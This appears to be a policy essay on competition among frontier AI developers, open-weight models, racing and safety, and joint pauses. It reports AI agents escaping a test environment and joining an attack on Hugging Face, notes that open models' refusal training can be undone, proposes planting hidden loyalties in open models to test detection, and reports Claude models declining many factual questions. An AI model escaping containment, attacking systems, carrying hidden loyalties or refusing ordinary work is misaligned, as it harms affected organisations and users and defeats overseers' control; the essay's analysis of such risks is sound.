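The AI Now Institute argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google will profit whichever model wins, because developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train models and answer users' questions. In early 2025, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI was spending more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. Even CoreWeave, a newer cloud company backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, depended almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft, with which it was trying to compete.

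Cheaper models don't necessarily weaken the cloud companies. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but Amazon's rose. AI Now explains that if models become cheap, the advantage shifts to companies that own data centers and popular products. Google can put Gemini into its search engine, where millions of people will use it without choosing it over a competitor. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

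AI Now also said there was little market demand for AI, but Anthropic's revenue has since made that judgment out of date. Rising demand strengthens the argument about cloud companies, though, because Anthropic has to get the computing for every additional question to Claude from someone. The cloud companies do limit one another, since a customer unhappy with Amazon's terms can get the same Claude model from Google or Microsoft. The market looks much less competitive to someone starting a new frontier developer. They would need computing on a scale that few companies can supply, and the most likely suppliers already have their own models or stakes in other developers.

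### Strong models that most customers couldn't buy

In 2026, competition often failed to push developers to sell their best systems before rivals sold similar ones. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview could find software flaws without human help, and it gave the model to selected partners before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Other AI tools were improving too, so Mythos may not explain the whole increase. But if it caused much of the increase, access to the model was extremely valuable.

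PYMNTS and Hindustan Times report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber was competing with Mythos by November, but that both companies still vetted their buyers. Safety was the obvious reason for the vetting.

A company might also restrict access to charge selected customers more. Anthropic's prices don't fit that explanation, because Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2.

Customers got most of what Mythos could do about two months after the April announcement, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic described it as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Competition may have hurried the release, though a company with no rivals would also have wanted the revenue. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, Mowshowitz wrote that many users already missed it dearly. Those users could still buy rivals' models, so at least for them, the leading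 models weren't interchangeable.

### How different are the rivals?

Some evidence supports O'Reilly's worry about models becoming too similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers, such as for ideas or creative writing, and tested more than 70 models. In one experiment, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. On other requests, models from different companies sometimes used the same phrases word for word.

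The researchers also had 25 people rate each answer or compare it with another. Automatic scoring systems matched the human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. Developers use similar systems to train their models, so training may push all the models toward an average taste that many users don't share. Developers also train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on text from each other's models.

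Jiang and colleagues measured ideas and wording, so models that write the same metaphor may still differ in which medical questions they refuse or how they discuss abortion. The models they tested are also at least a year old. Current models clearly differ in their skills. In Anthropic figures reported by Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated robot, against 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat both at automating business tasks. A company can therefore choose among models with different skills for its warehouse robots, though a novelist who wants an unusual image may get much the same suggestions from all three.

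### Could one company pull away?

All this evidence comes from a period when people still directed most AI research. Cotra accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but she thinks this could end once AI systems match people at AI research. Each new model would then speed up work on the next. A company a few months ahead at that point might soon have systems so much stronger than everyone else's that people would have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". She says much depends on how fast AI improves once the process starts.

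Epoch's index has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year. At 15 points a year, a three-month lead amounts to 3.75 points. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would amount to 37.5 points, which is more than the gap of about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The larger number assumes that the follower speeds up late. Suppose the leader builds an AI that makes its research ten times faster, and the follower, still working at the old pace, needs three months to build an equally good one. By then the leader is 37.5 points ahead. If the follower's slightly weaker AI also made its research ten times faster from the first day, the gap would stay at 3.75 points, and the leader would be only nine days ahead. If the follower had fewer chips and its research became only five times faster, it would be 22.5 points behind after three months, and the gap would still be growing.

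The follower's progress would also depend on what it could learn from the leader. If the leader sold its new model, rivals could use it in their own research. This is one advantage of Cotra's proposal that companies sell the models they use internally.

The arrival of reasoning models is a small precedent. Epoch finds that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. OpenAI released those first models, and by December 2024 it was 7.5 points ahead of its best rival, twice the three-month lead in the example. Google passed OpenAI at the end of March 2025. Rivals could see from OpenAI's products that the method worked, but they would find it harder to copy an advantage that came from an AI system they had never seen.

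Naam thinks the feedback loop between AI and AI research is still too weak for any developer to pull far ahead. The index supports him so far. The record score rose about 15 points a year between September 2024 and August 2025, and at about the same rate from then until June 2026. If AI were rapidly speeding up its own development, the rate should have increased. But the index mostly covers models that companies have released, so it could miss a sudden improvement in an unreleased model. Steady progress could also hide a strengthening feedback loop if other sources of progress were running out.

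In August 2026, a claim circulated that Dario Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." The investor Gavin Baker quoted the remark on the podcast "All In" and said several people he trusted had told him about it. Kahn reports that Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief communications officer, called this "complete and utter nonsense." David Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't directly addressed the quotation.

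Amodei responded to the broader accusation by saying that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing to train and run, but that this is very different from saying only one or a few companies will exist. He thinks open models solve only part of the problem because they need computing too. His account fits AI Now's concern about who owns the computing. Baker's claim is second-hand and denied, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic intends, and even a confident prediction by Amodei wouldn't show that the company could achieve it.

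### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Gemini 4 Carbon's price was due to double on December 1, a useful test of competition. If many customers leave Carbon, or Google reverses the increase, competition is limiting prices. If nearly all of them stay, either Carbon is worth the extra money or switching is harder than it looks. Interviews with customers who considered leaving could help distinguish the two.

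Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its accounts will also help in judging how much competition limits it. Customers know the price of a token but not Anthropic's cost of producing it. If the company kept large margins over its running costs for years while rivals sold nearly equal models, competition would be weaker than falling prices suggest. The accounts would have to show training costs separately from those margins, because a developer has to recover those costs too.

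Cotra's argument can be tested by tracking the gap between the best company and the second best. Google closed a gap of 7.5 points in less than four months. If a larger gap kept growing for a year, even though the second-best company had as many chips, that would be strong evidence that she is right. Steady gaps among released models would be weaker evidence against her, because the decisive lead might be in a model that a company kept for its own researchers. To check for such a lead, companies would have to let an outside evaluator test their internal models and publish the scores.

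Researchers could easily repeat Jiang and colleagues' experiment on the models of late 2026, adding questions about religion, politics and medicine to the requests for metaphors. They could then count how often a person who was refused or lectured by one model would get a different response from another.

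## Do open models give users a real alternative?

If every closed model refused a request, a customer could still use an open-weight one. It would be less capable than the best closed models, but how much less depends on the measure.

### How far open models trail

The usual estimate that open models lag closed ones by about four months comes from Epoch AI. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better. Epoch resampled its test results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous test, because the closed model could be ahead in the other 95%. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

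Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points. The best score has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year, so 8 points is six to seven months of progress, which fits the stricter figure better. Even that may be too low, because closed developers don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half. However, outside companies often host the open models for private tests, and poor hosting may lower the models' scores.

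The difference in quality can also be large even when the lag is short. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for that comparison, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a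 human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. The network had no defenders, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

In 2025 AISI had measured open models lagging closed ones by six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched only closed models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that open models might not repeat those jumps.

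Later results offer some support for that warning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't prove that the gap has widened again.

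### Prices and use

Open models are much cheaper per token, but they lose some of that advantage if they use more tokens. AISI therefore also compared the cost of completing cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| | Closed model | Open model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million input tokens, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: $4.00 | DeepSeek's lowest rate: $0.15 | 27 |
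| One solved cyber task | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One solved cyber task | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

The token prices come from Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). GLM-5.2, the stronger of AISI's two open models, saved customers much less than V4-Pro did. Developers of open models can also raise their prices, as DeepSeek did for its newest flagship models in August, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. If the weights are public, though, a customer can buy the same model from another host.

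Developers now use open models heavily. On OpenRouter, the marketplace Fradkin studied, open models handled 69% of tokens in June 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. On Vercel's similar service, the open share rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to more than 71% in September, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. But open models received only about 23% of the estimated spending on Vercel. Those shares imply that the average closed token cost about eight times as much as the average open one.

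### Nagle and Yue's study

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied the market before this shift, using daily OpenRouter data on prices and use from May to September 2025 and test scores from two independent sites. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on graduate-level science questions. In early 2025 they took 13 weeks to match a new closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

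Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and did better on a given test. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. If every customer with such an alternative had switched, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70%. Applying that reduction to the whole market, they estimated savings of $24.8 billion in 2025.

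Customers didn't necessarily waste that money. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching and any qualities the tests don't measure, and it assumes that other customers behave like OpenRouter's, who account for just under 1% of the market. Some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

In a second calculation, Nagle and Yue estimated that total spending would rise by only 1% to 3.5% if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. This may understate how much open models matter, because it assumes that closed developers wouldn't raise their prices. In the earlier pricing example, Nagle and Yue's method would have valued the open model at zero because nobody bought it, even though it kept the leader's price at 35 instead of 60.

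### Why customers keep paying for closed models

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons why open models aren't more widely used, but can't tell which matter most. One is that companies build their software around a particular model. Nagle says in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that "it's not going to be trivial to switch to an open model." Customers may also want a large supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. Some customers mistakenly believe that using an open model exposes their data to the public, or that a Chinese model running on their own servers could send their questions to China.

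The rapid growth since then makes some of these explanations less convincing. The open share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 21% in mid-2025 to 69% a year later. If switching costs were the main obstacle, the share should have risen more slowly, unless most of the growth came from new software. The AI startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 and expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. But on LaunchLemonade, a platform for regulated industries, Claude and ChatGPT were still the most popular.

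Many companies use both open and closed models. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to eventually handle 95% of business requests, with the other 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a split would explain why open models process most of Vercel's tokens while closed models account for most of the spending.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that closed developers can still charge high prices for important work. In its data, models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the study compares different models, and the better ones usually cost more, so differences in quality could hide the effect of price.

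### What DeepSeek R1 changed

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, its leading reasoning model.

A week later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. On January 31 the company released o3-mini, which cost 63% less per token than its predecessor, o1-mini. Altman also said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In June OpenAI cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80%, and in August it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss.

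OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1's release, and promised it for around the end of January, so it didn't create the model in response to R1. The lower price may not have been a response either. At the yearly rates that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for science and mathematics, the cost of a given level of performance would have fallen by roughly 45% to 60% in the four and a half months between o1-mini and o3-mini. But those rates partly cover the period after R1, so they don't show what would have happened without it.

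OpenAI attributed the June price cut, which came almost five months after R1, to a more efficient way of running o3. Altman's comments make it easier to connect the gpt-oss models to R1, though he didn't say that R1 was the only reason for them.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Even if that is true, R1 could have affected prices, because OpenAI might have cut them to keep customers from leaving. The evidence indicates that R1 probably hastened some releases and helped persuade OpenAI to publish weights, but its effect on prices is unknown.

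### The limits of a downloaded model

The largest open models won't run on an ordinary computer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, while a top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for such a card match the performance of frontier models within a year, so people who run models on their own machines may be up to a year behind.

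Most customers will therefore rent an open model from a host. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and Microsoft offering GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. A customer can easily leave any one of 16 hosts, but switching would offer no protection from a law that applied to all of them.

Training a successor is much harder than running a copy. Epoch estimates that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would take about 2,800 chips 100 days at the chip speed assumed earlier. A hospital couldn't afford this, but many governments could, if they also found the researchers and paid for the experiments before the final run. An exclusive license with Forethought's compute limit would still allow training runs a hundred times larger than V4-Pro's, though a capability limit might forbid them.

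Most users of open models have to wait for someone else to publish a better one. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term costs. They infer that companies publish models mainly for longer-term reasons, which can change. Meta published its Llama models for years, then withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. In August it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. Companies that had built products on Llama couldn't count on Meta to publish the next version.

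Dependence on China is another risk. The five most-used models on OpenRouter in early October all came from Chinese companies. If the Chinese government told the country's developers to stop publishing weights, customers everywhere would immediately lose their best source of new open models. They would still have American ones. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family, and Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, released its first open-weight model in July.

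David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make a broader objection in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that it doesn't by itself reduce the concentration of power, because a few large companies still control most of the computing, data and development tools. Chinese open models have since given users many more developers to choose from, a larger change than the paper's argument would suggest. The computing problem remains, because hosts and developers still need chips.

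### The misuse objection and the defenders' reply

The main objection to open models, which Altman raised, is that nobody can recall them. AISI adds that developers can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers met little resistance from the open models they evaluated. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. These tests measure what the models can do, but they don't show how much harm people have caused with them.

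AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, companies can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an open model gives everyone the same ability. A shorter lag would strengthen competition by giving customers a better alternative, but it would also leave defenders less time.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need access too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a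 week and a hospital can't.

Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a typical hospital, so its success is weak evidence that hospitals could do the same. Restricted release can give defenders who pass vetting a stronger tool than any open model, without giving it to attackers. A freelance security consultant who fails the vetting would have to rely on an open model. Whether open release makes people safer overall depends partly on how many defenders are in that position and how many attackers would otherwise lack a capable model.

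### Prices, access, values and politics

Open models are most useful to users as protection against losing access. When the US government's order took Fable 5 off the market in June, users could turn to the open model GLM-5.2, but they also had other closed models. An open model would have mattered much more if the order had covered every closed American model.

How much open models lower prices depends on the task. A company that summarizes documents can threaten to switch from a closed developer to an open model, but the threat is much weaker if the company needs the best available programming model. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing closed developers' prices for tasks that open models have recently learned to do with their prices for tasks that open models still can't do. If prices fell faster for the first group, after allowing for changes in running costs, open models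 would be the likely reason.

Users can retrain an open model whose refusals they dislike, but most don't have the skill, and a slant that nobody has noticed will remain in every copy. Independent experts can at least study the weights without the developer's permission. Researchers could plant hidden loyalties in some open models and test whether outside experts find them more often when they can study the weights than when they can only ask the model questions.

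Open models have the least effect on a developer's political influence. A company that loses customers has less money for lobbying, but a published model doesn't stop a developer from proposing laws. Large companies do lobby for open models, as Nvidia and Meta did in July.

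## Would one developer be safer than several?

Rivals and open models limit what a developer can charge and whom it can shut out. They could also make AI more dangerous if developers skip safety work to keep up with one another. A short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute presents a mathematical model of this risk.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

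A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When *μ* is large, teams differ a lot in ability, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or chooses complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) is above 1.

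With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team can gain by changing its level alone. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Each extra win is worth 0.5, because its AI avoids disaster half the time, so the team gains half a point. But the half of races it would have won anyway are now one point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses half a point. Both teams would be twice as well off with complete safety, but then either could gain by cutting its safety a little.

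If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the chance of disaster is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), as long as *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1. If everyone knows everything, the leading team's safety level is *Δ*/*e* (up to a maximum of 1), where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) when *μ* is larger than *e*. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these risks:

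| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

More hostility raises the risk in this model, and more teams usually do too. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, because a team may cut safety if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Extra teams can reduce the risk if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

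The information result counts against OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity over time, since a close rival might respond by hurrying. But the model leaves out agreements, and companies can't verify a joint slowdown if they know nothing about one another. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

The model also assumes that complete safety is possible and only requires going slower. A team with no rivals would therefore choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. This assumes that a lone developer is careful and competent, which is much of what advocates of a single developer need to show. The model treats AI as one race with one winner, although AI companies have earned billions without being first. It includes no government and no customers who might reject an unsafe product. A commenter quoted in LessWrong's *ai arms race* suggested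 adding a regulator, and argued that an AI might have to be fairly safe to be useful. The model shows how racing could cause a disaster, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

### Counting the chances of disaster

In the race model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas the earlier example of ten developers counted every project as a separate danger. If five independent projects each carry a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A single project is safer than those five only if its own risk is below 22.6%.

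The projects probably aren't independent, since developers share methods and training text. About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If such failures have a common cause, five developers are less dangerous than the simple calculation implies.

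Suppose there is a 4% chance that a shared flaw makes all five projects fail together, and each project also has about a 1% risk of failing on its own. Each project's total risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one disaster falls to 8.9%.

| Five projects | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 5% risk each, independent | 22.6% |
| 5% risk each, mostly from a shared flaw | 8.9% |
| 5% risk each, entirely from a shared flaw | 5% |
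| Racing raises each independent risk to 8% | 34.1% |
| Regulation cuts each independent risk to 2.5% | 11.9% |

A badly run monopoly with a 10% risk would be safer than five independent projects at 5% each, but more dangerous than five 5% projects that had mostly the same flaws. A monopoly might be worse run because it has no competitor looking for its mistakes.

The number of dangerous models each company trains also matters. A licensee that trained one a year, each with an independent 5% risk, would reach the same 22.6% total risk after five years. A license helps only if it leads to fewer dangerous models or safer ones.

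Dario Amodei argues in his November essay that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on developers' choices, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it very small. That is a good reason not to treat the 5% as a constant. But if one of the five independent developers eliminated its own risk, the total would fall only from 22.6% to 18.5%, so his strategy works only if Anthropic also changes what its rivals do.

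### Can rivals make one another safer?

Amodei calls the spread of good safety practices among rivals a "race to the top". He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race to superintelligence.

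Forethought expects competition to produce safer systems to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly argues that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. But customers reward the kinds of safety that protect them, and the worst risks fall mostly on other people. A shop owner whose AI agent deletes her records will look for another one, but she is much less likely to notice that the developer's weights are easy to steal or that its model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

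Regulation could deal with some of those risks. In 2024, Forethought judged it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between western projects, though it named this as a point on which it might be wrong. Congress had passed no such law by the end of November 2026. This makes Forethought's position look weaker, but it adds little to the case for a license, because a Congress that can't agree on safety tests is unlikely to agree to ban all developers but one.

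Forethought's other main reply is that China would respond. Pooling American chips could lengthen the American lead and allow more caution later, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might cancel the gain, and China might centralize too, perhaps more efficiently. Forethought concludes that centralizing wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably accept more concentration of power for a small gain in safety.

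### Information security

A single developer could have better security than several competing developers and still make the theft of model weights more likely. Suppose five companies each face two serious theft attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that somebody steals a leading model in a given year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A single project with stronger defenses might cut the success rate to 2%. If it faced the same ten attempts, the yearly risk would fall to about 18%, but if it attracted thirty, the risk would rise to about 45%.

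Thieves would have good reason to try harder, since no other American company would have anything as valuable. Forethought adds that they might start earlier, before the project had finished its defenses. Because China has the resources and the motive to do both, Forethought thinks centralizing would do more to stop weaker groups from stealing models than to stop China.

Merging AI projects doesn't necessarily reduce the number of weak points in their security. Each separate project adds its own security systems, which can have flaws, but weak points also increase with total size, because every additional employee or building gives a spy another way in. A national project that employed far more people than the separate companies combined could be easier to penetrate.

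Governments could instead require strong security at several companies, and some companies are already improving it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face incident. Competition didn't prevent this work, but the number of vulnerabilities at Anthropic suggests that many had gone unfixed, and neither report shows that the new defenses could stop a foreign intelligence agency.

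Guarding a model's weights better also wouldn't stop rivals from learning from its answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. It cites an estimate that America's advantage in computing power should put it about 13 months ahead, and that distillation lets China close about half of that gap. Rivals could also distill a licensee's model if the licensee sold it widely.

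### What developers did despite competition

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse.

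The exercise shows that direct competitors can inspect one another's work, whereas a sole licensee would have no peer to inspect its own. But it covered only models that were already on sale, and either company could have refused to take part. Cooperation can also give competitors power over each other. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it.

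OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says OpenAI also slowed broader development and paused work on its next Astra model. Anthropic said the same month that it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost".

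On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The research group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, a six-week stop gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have in 2025. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, though it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work.

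The skeptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. In its share prospectus in October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that its products kept arriving on schedule.

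These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no developer dares to slow down. They are weaker evidence that competition leaves enough time for safety, because OpenAI's pauses followed a serious failure and every pause involved only part of a company's work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer may also show some caution if it has a lead or doesn't much mind a rival winning.

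Anthropic's rule for using new models in research gives a rough idea of how much competition limits the company. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. He may think two weeks is a sensible first experiment, but the difference is what one would expect from a company that is afraid to wait longer than its competitors.

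OpenAI says it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company gave the cost of its September pause as a reason for common rules. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that pausing alone would mainly change which company was ahead.

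### Does competition law forbid a joint pause?

No law stops one company from pausing on its own. An agreement between companies to pause is legally riskier, because the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts generally condemn the agreement without considering its justification.

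In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) writes that a court could treat a joint pause as one of these output limits. Even if the court weighed the pause's benefits, it might not count safety as one. The National Society of Professional Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

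The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors. A formal agreement to stop together is the riskiest. Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

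Other specialists are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, as saying that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads the division now, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern. A 2014 federal policy already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

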